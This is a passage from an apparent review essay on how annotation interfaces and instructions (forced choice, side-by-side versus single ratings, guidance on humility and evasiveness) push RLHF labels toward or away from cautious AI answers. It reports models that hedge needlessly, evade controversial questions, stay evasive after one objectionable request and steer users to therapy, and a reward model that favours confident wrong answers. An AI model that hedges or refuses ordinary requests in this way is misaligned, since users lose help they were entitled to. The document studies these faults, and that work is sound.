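Their first result was that the compromise effect, in which an option gains share by being in the middle of a set, became weaker when people were allowed to buy nothing. The effect would make a shopper who can't decide between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one more likely to choose the mid-priced one if a very expensive camera were added. Simonson had proposed in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) that people who are unsure what they want pick the option with the best reasons behind it, and "it's neither the cheapest nor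 the most expensive" is an easy reason to give. Having to justify the choice to someone else may make the middle option more appealing still.

As an invented example, suppose 100 shoppers must each buy a camera, and 30 choose the cheap one, 45 the mid-priced one and 25 the expensive one. Now suppose they can leave without buying, and 20 do, including 14 who had chosen the mid-priced camera only because they had no clear preference. The mid-priced camera's share of sales falls from 45% to 39% (31 of 80), although nobody's opinion of any camera has changed.

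Later research on repeated product choices supports the same conclusion. In three online experiments, the compromise effect appeared when participants had to choose a product but not when they could choose none.

Dhar and Simonson's second result is that "all-average" products, which are average on every dimension, also lost share when people had the option of buying nothing. *Context Effects without a Context* (2005) distinguishes these products from compromise options. A compromise option is in the middle relative to the other options on offer, while an all-average option is middling by a fairly independent standard. For example, a hotel with three stars out of five for both comfort and location would be all-average whatever hotels it appeared beside.

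### From three cameras to two answers

The compromise effect, in which buyers favour a mid-priced camera, doesn't show that forced comparisons favour cautious answers, because it needs at least three options and a pair has no middle one. By analogy, though, people who must choose between two answers without knowing what they want may take whichever is easier to defend. The consumer experiments don't establish that this is the more cautious answer. It may well be for a question about mixing medicines, but for the capital of a small country, a plain correct statement is surely easier to defend than "I think it may be".

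Ranking is a partial exception because a set of four or more answers, like those OpenAI's annotators ranked for InstructGPT, can have a middle option. If a set included a refusal, an answer padded with warnings and a direct answer, the padded answer would be the compromise, and an unsure annotator might rank it first for that reason. OpenAI's method would then turn the ranking into pairs, including one in which the padded answer beats the direct one. But ranking a whole set is a different task from choosing one item to buy, so the preference for a compromise may be weaker or absent in ranking.

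The result on all-average options should carry over better, since an option can be average by an outside standard with only one rival beside it. It does not cover every kind of caution, though. Consider how the four kinds would score on usefulness and on safety:

- An open refusal is as safe as possible and close to useless, so it is an extreme option on both counts.
- An evasive reply is nearly as useless, though pleasanter to read.
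- A hedged answer gives some help and takes a limited risk, which makes it a plausible all-average option.
- An answer padded with warnings is similar. The useful part is still there, if harder to find.

If forcing a choice makes people more likely to pick middling options, it should increase the share of hedged and padded answers they pick more than the share of refusals. This is a guess based on two lines of research, but researchers could test it by showing annotators the same pairs with and without the option not to choose.

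One consumer study used exactly two options. Schrift and Parker (2014), in *Staying the Course*, offered 106 paid online participants a word-search puzzle on either capital cities or famous actors. One group had to choose one of these topics. A second group could also answer "neither", and a third could also choose famous ballet dancers. Nobody in either group chose the added option.

The shares choosing each topic did not differ between the groups, but participants who could have said "neither" worked on their puzzle longer. They averaged 418 seconds, against 290 for those who could not and 283 for those with the unwanted third topic. In a second experiment with 189 people, those who could reject both tasks attempted 6.5 problems, while those who had to choose attempted 5.4. Schrift and Parker think that choosing something over nothing convinces people that they value it.

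The stable shares are weak evidence against the claim that forcing a choice always changes which option wins. Each group had only about 35 members, too few to reveal a moderate shift. Many participants also presumably knew whether they were better at capitals or actors, so offering them an option to decline would probably not change many choices. Parker and Schrift (2011) had argued earlier, in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, that an option to decline can alter people's choices even when nobody takes it, by changing how they compare the other options.

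Schrift and Parker's results on persistence also raise the possibility that an annotator who has to pick a winner thousands of times, often between two poor answers, puts less effort into each comparison than one who can say "neither". This too is speculative, because they measured effort on a task people had chosen rather than how carefully people judge.

### One hundred annotators and one pair

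An invented example shows how much annotators without a preference can matter. Of 100 annotators comparing a direct answer with a cautious one, 33 clearly prefer the direct answer, 27 clearly prefer the cautious one, and 40 have no preference.

Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 33 prefer the direct answer, 27 prefer the cautious one, and 40 think neither is clearly better. If the 40 can say so and the developer leaves them out, the direct answer wins 33 to 27. If they have to choose and 70% of them pick the cautious answer, perhaps because it seems more responsible, the cautious answer gains 28 votes and the direct answer gains 12, so the cautious answer wins 55 to 45.

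Inverting the Bradley-Terry formula turns these counts into scores. The cautious answer's lead in score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its wins to the direct answer's wins.

| What the 40 do | Cautious wins | Direct wins | Cautious answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they have no preference, and the developer leaves them out | 27 | 33 | −0.20 |
| Choose at random | 47 | 53 | −0.12 |
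| 70% pick the cautious answer | 55 | 45 | +0.20 |
| 70% pick the direct answer | 39 | 61 | −0.45 |

The lead moves from −0.20 in the first row to +0.20 in the third, although no annotator has changed their mind. Of the 55 votes for the cautious answer, 28 came from annotators with no preference.

The last row changes only the tie-breaker. If undecided annotators favour the answer that is quicker to read or sounds more confident, forcing them to choose more than doubles the direct answer's lead. This tie-breaker is at least as plausible as a cautious one, given the earlier finding that people rate confident-sounding text more highly. Forced choice amplifies the effect of whichever cue undecided annotators share, and the format itself doesn't make that cue favour caution.

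The result reverses if more than 23 of the 40 undecided annotators, or 57.5%, choose the cautious answer. A slight lean is enough because the undecided annotators outnumber either side and the two sides are close in size. If only 10 annotators were undecided and the other counts stayed the same, more than 8 of the 10 would have to choose the cautious answer.

Agreement rates give only a rough check on the figure of 40 in 100, but they show that it isn't an absurd assumption. Suppose everyone with a preference had the same one, everyone else tossed a coin, and the coin-tossers were spread evenly across the pairs. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's annotators would then mean that about a third of the labels were coin tosses, and the 63% at Anthropic would mean that about half were. Real differences of opinion also lower agreement, so the true share of coin tosses could be well below these figures.

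Some interfaces would not force the 40 to count. On Anthropic's early scale, a comparison would have been left out of the data if the annotator clicked near the middle, as instructed for equal replies, but kept if the annotator felt obliged to have an opinion and clicked a little further to one side.

Pasch's figures for Chatbot Arena allow a rough check with real refusals. Users declared a tie in 41% of the comparisons that involved an ethical refusal. Even if the site had removed the tie button and users had broken every tie in favour of the refusal, refusals would still have won only 49% of these comparisons.

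Yet random tie-breaking would have made refusals look much better than the decided votes do. Splitting the ties evenly gives refusals 28.5 wins to 71.5 losses and roughly halves their Bradley-Terry deficit, from 1.85 points to 0.92. This calculation assumes that no annotator leans toward caution, so the gain comes entirely from random choices. Some of those ties were probably between two refusals or two equally useless replies, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

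Whether the smaller deficit is a distortion depends on what the developer wants to measure. A developer who counts each tie as half a win for each side would get the same 28.5 to 71.5, and could reasonably call it a fair summary of what users think. Random tie-breaking adds noise but no bias compared with that method, and looks biased only when compared with leaving ties out.

The 70% in the example is assumed, but a developer could measure it by asking annotators twice. In a survey of breast-cancer patients in six European countries, patients first chose between treatment A, treatment B and no treatment, and anyone who chose no treatment then had to pick A or B. With annotators, the first question would identify those with no preference, and the second would show which answer they choose when forced.

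### Which way do unsteady judgements lean?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined Converse's question using data about language models. They looked for cases where the same person had scored nearly the same material more than once, and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs (about one in five) were inconsistent. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

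The researchers then examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, meaning judgements a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Four looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled. These proportions describe only answers that changed, so they don't imply that more than half of all scores have no real opinion behind them.

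The classification also relied on the researchers' own view of what a person could reasonably have a preference about. They judged that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they counted a changed score for a greeting as a non-attitude. This rule would also count changed scores as non-attitudes when an annotator's patience with canned greetings varied from day to day.

One of the constructed preferences involved a cautious reply. When someone asked "Is Kanye a good role model?", the model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging a person's character requires care. The same annotator scored this reply 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a reader could defensibly see it as either properly balanced or evasive. Annotators who are torn in this way care about the answer, but their judgement depends on which consideration comes to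 mind first, and a question or instruction on the screen could easily supply that consideration.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request is, from 0 to 100. The researchers compared ratings of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of essentially the same request. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

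In this dataset, less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, the opposite of what we would expect if people fell back on caution when their judgement was unsteady. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

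This is the only evidence here on which way inconsistent annotators of AI material lean, and it counts against the idea that doubt makes people more cautious. It is a limited guide to forced choices. It compares different people, so it doesn't show what any one person does when unsure. The annotators were also judging requests, and someone who considers a request harmless may still prefer a reply with a warning. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a person who scores nearly every request between 90 and 100 can't be very inconsistent and will also have a high average.

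Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can defend training on it. The same argument applies to the 28 annotators in the invented example who chose the cautious answer without a clear preference, but only if they would also lean toward that answer on other reasonable screens.

PRISM and PluriHarms can't show whether forced choices would be that stable, because both record scores instead of forced choices. An annotator who gives the direct answer 80 and the cautious answer 60 on Monday, then 65 and 45 on Friday, is inconsistent by the 15-point standard but prefers the direct answer both times. Another who scores them 62 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 62 on Friday, is consistent by that standard but would have picked a different answer each day in a forced choice.

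## Do people judge answers differently side by side than one at a time?

They often do. When 33 annotators rated answers one at a time and also compared the same answers in pairs, the two tasks gave the same preference only 60% of the time. Some of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency, and nobody has reported whether the rest helps or hurts cautious answers. Research on buying and hiring has found that preferences change in regular ways when people see their options together. If the same patterns hold for chatbot answers, side-by-side comparison would favour some kinds of caution and count against others.

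### Features that are hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw both offered more for the larger, torn one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller, intact one tended to offer more. Hsee calls judging the options side by side "joint evaluation" and judging only one of them "separate evaluation".

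Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they all know that a torn cover is bad. Hsee argues that this is why people who see only one dictionary base what they will pay on its cover. When they see a second dictionary, they can compare the numbers of entries and take those into account too.

In another of Hsee's experiments, 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

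| | 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | 10 programs, grades of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students valued the experienced candidate $6,400 higher when the two candidates appeared side by side, and the one with good grades $1,500 lower. Those who saw only one candidate also rated, from 1 to 4, how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant. Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs.

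Hsee then kept the products the same and changed what people knew about them. One CD player held 20 discs, and another held 5 but had less distortion. Students who saw only one player offered $256 for the 20-disc player and $212 for the 5-disc player. Students who saw both offered $204 for the 20-disc player and $228 for the 5-disc player. When Hsee told other students the best and worst distortion figures on the market, the reversal disappeared, and students offered more for the 5-disc player whether they saw one player or both.

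People who lack such a yardstick also give very similar ratings to very different things. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 on the strength of an unfamiliar exam. Among students given no information about the exam, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for 1,400. Among students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the average rating rose from 3.0 to 8.3. An annotator who is new to a project and has no idea how good or bad the model's answers get is in a similar position when rating one answer alone.

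Length is an obvious feature of this kind, since 200 words is neither long nor short until a 60-word answer appears beside it. The effect on caution depends on the kind:

- An open refusal is easy to judge alone, because anyone can see that it gives no help. A second answer should change its standing relatively little.
- An evasive reply that seems acceptable alone should do worse beside a full answer.
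- Warnings could gain. Someone who reads the direct ibuprofen answer alone may never think of stomach ulcers, but will notice the omission beside an answer that mentions them. The direct answer could also expose the warnings as clutter.
- A hedge beside a flat "yes" shows the annotator that the answers differ in certainty, but not which degree of certainty is right. An annotator who knows the facts can punish a needless hedge. One who doesn't may go by tone.

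One result that Hsee and colleagues review is evidence against the idea that comparison always favours caution. In a study of voting, people considered a candidate who would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and another who would bring 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. They voted for the convicted candidate when they saw both, but rated the clean one higher when they saw one at a time. A clean record is a sort of safety, and people gave it more weight when they judged the candidates separately. Annotators might likewise judge a visibly risky answer more harshly when they can't see how much more useful it is than another answer.

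### When one attribute matters most

People choosing between two options also tend to favour the one that is better on the most important attribute, more than their own stated trade-offs would justify. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic called this the prominence effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988).

One of their experiments concerned two candidates for a job as a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, while B scored 78 and 91. Most people who had to choose picked A. Other participants saw the same candidates with one score missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive, a task called matching. Their numbers typically implied that they would have preferred B.

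Suppose B's human-relations score is missing and someone fills in 85 to make the two candidates equal. That number implies a preference, because it treats A's eight-point technical lead as worth nine points of human relations. B's real score is 91, a 15-point lead, so by that trade-off B should win comfortably. Yet when people choose between the two, being "the better engineer" is apparently a good enough reason to pick A.

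Annotators don't do matching tasks, so the prominence effect matters here only if it also makes choices differ from ratings. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that it does, to a degree. Participants favoured the option that was better on the main attribute most often when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option, less often when they rated the options, and least often when they matched options or put a money value on them. Anthropic's early scale asked for strength of preference, so it should show about as much of the effect as a plain choice.

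*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the difference arises because people give the main attribute more weight when their task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal. Picking the better of two answers requires telling them apart. Scoring a single answer involves neither task, which fits the intermediate result for ratings.

These findings suggest that asking annotators to choose between answers, rather than rate each one, could favor cautious answers. Suppose an annotator gives the direct ibuprofen answer 8 for usefulness and 5 for safety, and gives an answer full of warnings 5 and 7. If both qualities have equal weight, the direct answer wins by 6.5 to 6. But if the annotator considers safety most important, and choosing raises its weight from 50% to 70%, the answer with warnings wins by 6.4 to 5.9, even though the annotator's scores for usefulness and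 safety haven't changed. The winner changes once the weight on safety passes 60%.

The prediction holds only if safety is the prominent attribute. If an annotator cares most about usefulness, choosing between two answers should make usefulness count for more than it would in separate ratings, which favors the direct answer. OpenAI told its annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, so the prominence effect could have made InstructGPT's labels less cautious than separate ratings would have been.

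Researchers could test this by asking annotators which quality matters most to them, then randomly assigning them to either rate or compare the same answers. The prediction would be wrong if annotators who named safety and compared answers picked the safer one no more often than similar annotators' ratings implied. If comparing answers also shifted those who named usefulness toward caution, something other than prominence would have to explain their shift.

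Max Bazerman, a co-author of the 1999 review, and two other colleagues offered another explanation: people give more weight to what they think they *should* consider when they judge options side by side, and to what they *want* to consider when they judge them one at a time. Caution seems an obvious "should", but it is hard to know in advance which attributes are "shoulds" and which are "wants". In a study of a dispute between neighbours, 75% of participants who saw both settlements found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each, but 71% favoured the equal split when they rated the settlements one at a time. Bazerman classed the money as the "should" and equality as the "want", though many readers would have guessed the reverse. Hsee and colleagues make the same objection, and add that the theory can't explain why telling people the range of distortion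 figures removed the reversal for CD players.

### The same annotators in both formats

The closest test with chatbot answers is Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early training data, half from the "helpful" collection and half from the "harmless" one. The annotators had an hour of training, with examples covering helpfulness, harmlessness and made-up facts. The researchers did not define "quality", so that annotators would apply their own standards.

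In the single-rating task, annotators read one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 5. In the comparison task, they saw both answers, chose A, B or "none", and said whether the winner was a little or much better. The same annotators did both tasks on the same answers, at different times and in a reshuffled order, and two people judged every pair.

Dsouza and Kovatchev measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For single ratings, they also inferred each annotator's preferred answer from which one the annotator scored higher.

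| | Two annotators, single ratings | Two annotators, comparisons | One annotator, ratings against comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on scores | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% | 12% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons give cleaner labels, a common reason for using them. The similar kappas in the first two columns count against that reason.

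The last column matters most for interface bias. Annotators expressed the same preference in both formats 60% of the time, compared with about 36% expected by chance. In only 12% of cases did they prefer one answer in one format and the other answer in the other format. In the remaining 28%, they had a preference in one format but not the other. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether either answer is better.

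Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and comparisons measure related but different things. They may be right, but the study can't show it because nobody repeated the same task. If annotators who did the comparisons twice had also matched themselves only 60% of the time, the change of format would not explain the mismatch. People do change their scores when the format stays fixed, as the annotator who scored one greeting at 10, 50 and 100 did.

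The researchers also listed the items on which two annotators differed sharply, about 10% of items in the rating task and 13% in the comparison task. The overlap between the two lists was only 0.25, from which they infer that an item's difficulty depends more on the format than on the item itself. But chance would give an overlap of a little over 0.1, so some items were probably difficult in both formats. With two annotators per item, one careless answer can put an item on one list and not the other.

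The experiment's move from ratings to comparisons also changed two things at once, adding a second answer to the screen and replacing a score with a choice. Hsee and colleagues point out that real choices always combine these changes, which makes it hard to tell whether evaluability or prominence is responsible. They also note that people who see options one after another may remember the earlier ones. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators rated both answers to every prompt, so their single ratings were not truly isolated, which may have made the formats look more alike than they are.

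The study doesn't show which format favours cautious answers more, because Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the harmless and helpful items in all their results and did not count refusals or hedges. A 12% reversal rate could affect the cautious answer's win rate in many ways. The win rate would stay the same if, in every hundred comparisons, six reversals favoured the cautious answer and six favoured the direct one, but it would rise by six percentage points if the split were nine to three.

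Some of the harmless items may not involve a contrast between caution and directness. In one pair, a user who wants to steal a car says they don't care about the law. Both answers refuse. One warns that theft is illegal and dangerous and suggests a taxi app, and the other lectures the user on why laws exist. The researchers have published the data, so someone could easily pick out the pairs in which only one answer refuses and check how often the refusal wins in each format.

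### Ratings against comparisons, and what happens in training

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran a similar comparison on answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early model. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, independently, comparisons in which annotators could call the answers equal. They report that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. In the 500 pairs that people judged, outright contradiction was much rarer:

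| Result for a pair | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 41% |
| One format has a winner, the other has a tie | 45% |
| The formats have opposite winners | 14% |

The 14% is close to Dsouza and Kovatchev's 12%. The 41% match rate is poor, since unrelated judgements with the same totals would have matched about 33% of the time.

Rating answers one at a time produced ties in 41% of pairs, and comparing them side by side produced ties in 31%. Hsee's exam experiment suggests one reason, which is that people give similar scores when they have no standard to judge against. A simpler explanation is that annotators gave the top score of 7 to a large share of answers, and two answers with that score tie even if the annotator prefers one. Bansal and colleagues also found that answers were closer in quality in inconsistent pairs than in consistent ones. The format, like forced choice,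 seems to matter most when annotators have the least basis for choosing between answers.

Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that annotators rated dense answers higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. In an example they discuss later, annotators chose the denser answer in the comparison but marked it down heavily when they rated it alone. These findings are too inconsistent to show whether an answer padded with warnings would do better in a comparison than when rated alone. The researchers asked annotators to consider harmlessness but did not report results for refusals.

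Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They had too few human labels for this, so they used labels from GPT-3.5. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked the best. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model.

When human judges compared answers side by side, Alpaca won 34% of the time without a reward model, 39% with one trained on ratings and 45% with one trained on comparisons. When human judges rated answers instead, the reward model trained on comparisons no longer had an advantage. It added 4.3 points, while the one trained on ratings added 5.

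A developer who uses comparisons for both labeling and testing will tend to find that comparisons work best. If the format made annotators favor warnings too much when labeling, it would do the same in the test, and the extra warnings would count as an improvement. Testing in a second format would at least reveal that the result depends on the format.

### Left, right, first, second

When annotators compare two answers, they may favor whichever comes first, a bias that can't affect single ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, but the researchers conclude that this gap reflects quality rather than position. When annotators saw the answers alone, they gave the top score to 23% of the first answers and 16% of the second.

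Models can be much more sensitive to order. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed. Ties made up 47% of its comparison labels. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a tendency to avoid commitment, but in many of these ties the model presumably picked a clear winner both times, based on position.

Order can't favour caution if the software places each answer at random. An annotator who always picks the answer on the left will then choose the cautious one half the time, which moves a lopsided result toward 50–50, as other careless clicking does. Order can bias the result when an answer's position depends on which model wrote it, for instance if a developer always shows the current model's answer first and a more cautious new model's answer second.

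### When the judge is a model

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested language models as judges in both formats. In one, the model saw two answers and picked the better one. In the other, it scored each answer alone, and the one that scored higher counted as the better answer. The researchers used ordinary pairs of answers and 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other looks more impressive but doesn't follow it.

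In one misleading pair, both answers respond to a request for an example of artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The impressive one lists applications in medicine, finance and transport without developing any of them. When GPT-3.5 compared the two, it chose the list for its breadth.

On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label 52% of the time when it scored answers singly and 36% when it compared them. Chance would give 50%, so when comparing, it chose the impressive answer more often than random guessing would. GPT-4o did far better, with 88% for single scores and a few points less for comparisons. Jeong and colleagues also read 100 explanations for wrong choices, and in 64 of them the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose.

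Ordinary pairs gave the opposite result. On 358 pairs with no ties, GPT-3.5 was right 88% of the time when it compared the two answers and 76% when it scored each one separately. GPT-4o was right 94% and 90% of the time, respectively. Seeing both answers together seems to help a model when the better-looking answer is actually better, and to hurt when it isn't.

Jeong and colleagues, citing psychological research from the 1970s, argue that people also fall back on superficial features when a task overloads them. They did not test annotators or count refusals or hedges, so any link to caution is conjecture. A misleading answer could well be one that opens with careful-sounding warnings and never gets to the point, or one that is confident but wrong.

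Other results on model judges concern caution but don't vary the format. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined refusals in cases where human annotators had disagreed, and reports that model judges favour refusals that suggest a solution or encourage the user to seek help over those that only decline. GPT-4V had given higher ratings to the hedged image descriptions that Liang and colleagues counted, so a model can favour hedges without choosing between two answers.

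### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A limited search found no experiment that randomly assigned annotators to single ratings or comparisons and then counted how often refusals or hedged answers won. Such an experiment would need three groups judging the same answers. The first would rate answers one at a time, the second would see two together and rate each, and the third would see two together and choose one.

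If annotators rated answers with warnings higher when they saw two answers together, evaluability would be the more likely cause, because that group would still be rating answers rather than choosing between them. If answers with warnings gained only when annotators had to choose, prominence would be the better explanation. A fourth group that repeated the single ratings a week later would provide the baseline that Dsouza and Kovatchev's study lacks.

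The experiment could be fairly small. Each group would need about 550 independent judgements of pairs in which exactly one answer refuses to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the refusals' win rate from 4% to 8%. Detecting a smaller change, or a change in a win rate near 50%, would take more judgements. For example, a five-point change from 50% would require nearly 1,600 per group.

Even with a clear result, developers would still have to decide which format to trust. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that experiments on joint and separate evaluation don't settle whether either is reliable. Single ratings are closer to ordinary use, since most people who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen read only one answer. But these people are also the least likely to notice if the answer leaves out a warning that matters to them.

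## How do written instructions change which answer wins?

Written instructions can favour caution whatever interface annotators use. OpenAI and Anthropic have described three cases in which they blamed the wording of their own instructions, or gaps in it, for labels that rewarded the wrong kind of caution. Researchers did not compare two versions of the instructions with the same annotators and answers in any of these cases. Anthropic's case comes closest, because the company later changed its guidance on evasive replies and recorded how a model scored under the new guidance.

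### The cannonball and the pumpkin

OpenAI told the annotators who worked on InstructGPT to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit what one doesn't know. Ouyang and colleagues later noticed that the model hedged on simple questions. They asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, which they thought would probably make the pumpkin explode. The model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, because too much depended on things like the ball's weight and the material of the pumpkin, and then listed several possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it.

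They suspected that the line about humility had led annotators to reward hedged answers, and that the reward model had learned the same preference. They offered this as only a partial explanation.

The people who wrote the instructions were well placed to make that guess, but they didn't test it. They chose the pumpkin question because it showed the fault, and they gave examples of hedging without reporting how often it occurred. To test the guess, they would have had to train a second model on labels from annotators who had never read the line about humility.

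The same example suggests another cause. Before this training, GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. Annotators would prefer a hedge to that answer even without an instruction about humility. If the confident answers in the training comparisons were often wrong, annotators could have trained the reward model to favor hedges just by judging accuracy correctly. But mistakes this absurd were presumably less common in those comparisons, because most of them used answers from a model already trained on human demonstrations.

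In its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI told annotators not to accept some hedged answers. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer would correct the false premise rather than say "It's not totally clear". But when the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said there was no clear answer and then described several theories. They classed this as a failure to spot a false premise, but it is also the kind of hedge that OpenAI had told annotators not to accept.

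The instruction to admit what you don't know is compatible with the instruction to be plain about what you do know, but applying both requires knowing which case is which. An annotator who doesn't know can still follow the first instruction by choosing the answer that sounds humble.

### When annotators choose the worse answer

Anthropic asked its annotators to choose the more helpful reply in one task and the more *harmful* reply in another, called red teaming, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues mostly left the annotators to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The helpfulness task produced about 118,000 comparisons and red teaming about 44,000.

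Reward models trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other, so they must have systematically favoured the answers labelled as worse in that task. The question shown to annotators was probably a large part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because the annotators also wrote different prompts for the two tasks.

Training a reward model for harmlessness requires counting the reply that the annotator did *not* choose as the better one. Suppose an annotator asks for help with a bank robbery and gets two replies, half a plan and "I can't answer that." The annotator picks the plan, so the refusal correctly counts as the winner.

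Asking annotators to choose the more harmful reply works less well when both replies are harmless. Suppose one is a stock refusal and the other explains why robbing a bank would be wrong and asks why the user is considering it. An annotator who is trying to get the model to misbehave may choose the explanation simply because it leaves more room for another attempt. The stock refusal then counts as the better reply. This example is conjecture, but Bai and colleagues identified a closely related problem. Each conversation continued from the worse reply, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but little about what a good reply looks like later in a difficult conversation. They called the missing skill "hostage negotiation".

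Earlier in the project, many of the researchers' models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed too much training on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The mix of training prompts therefore contributed to the problem along with the instructions. Asking annotators for the *less* harmful reply also caused difficulties. In early versions of the task, some annotators found it confusing to provoke the model and then reward it for resisting, and they made mistakes.

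The guidance for the helpfulness task favoured caution more directly, but not every kind of caution. One worked example was a request for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The model had no internet access, so Anthropic called an invented price of $317 a "terrible response". It considered a reply that only declined good, and one that admitted the limitation, suggested a search engine and then estimated a few hundred dollars better. Annotators who followed this example would have preferred a hedge with useful information to a bare refusal. The guidance also warned against filling time with irrelevant chatter.

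Partway through the project, Anthropic also sent a group of selected annotators a message with ideas for red teaming. One suggestion was to treat confident inaccuracy as harmful. If two replies make the same false claim and only one includes "I think", an annotator following this suggestion should pick the confident reply as more harmful, so the hedged reply wins.

Annotators don't always follow instructions. Anthropic told its annotators to be very suspicious of any web link, because the model often made links up, yet they often preferred replies with links that didn't work. In a separate test on examples written by Anthropic's researchers, a reward model scored a detailed but subtly wrong account of American elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". Checking a link or a fact takes time, while anyone can see whether a reply sounds modest. Instructions about tone may therefore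 affect the labels more than instructions about accuracy, even when the developer cares more about accuracy.

### A new rule about evasive replies

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant produced by this process often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They concluded that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. In a footnote, they added that asking crowdworkers to choose the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

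For new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers that if two replies were about equally harmless, they should choose the one that engaged with the request and explained the objection over the evasive one. Crowdworkers then compared replies from versions of several models saved at different points in training. Anthropic converted the wins and losses into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players and are higher for models that win more.

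One of the models was trained on the older human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and its harmlessness score fell late in training. The researchers suspected that the model was growing more evasive and that the crowdworkers were marking it down for this, as instructed. Its reward model still relied on labels from before the new rule, so training probably kept rewarding evasive answers that the crowdworkers now penalised.

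A falling harmlessness score could also mean that a model was becoming more dangerous. That was probably why the score also fell for a second model, which was trained only on the helpfulness labels. The researchers thought it had become more willing to help with requests such as how to make anthrax.

A separate measure helps distinguish the two explanations. In earlier red-teaming work, crowdworkers talked to one model at a time and rated from 0 to 4 how far they had succeeded in getting it to say something harmful. Anthropic trained a language model to predict those ratings and applied it to replies to 64 test prompts. By this measure, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the model trained on both sets of labels became less harmful. The model trained on both sets was therefore losing comparisons even as its replies became safer, as we would expect under the new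 rule.

This is the best causal evidence in the three cases, but the instructions weren't the only thing that changed. Anthropic had collected its older labels mainly through the crowdwork platforms Upwork and MTurk, while the new crowdworkers came from Surge AI. The new group might have disliked evasive replies without being told to. The models also started from different points than those in the earlier paper, which makes comparisons between the two papers less reliable.

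A rule for ties can decide many comparisons, because most replies from a fairly safe model are harmless. In an invented set of 100 comparisons between an evasive model and one that explains its refusals, both replies are harmless in 80, so the tie rule decides those. The evasive reply is safer in 15 of the other 20 and less safe in five.

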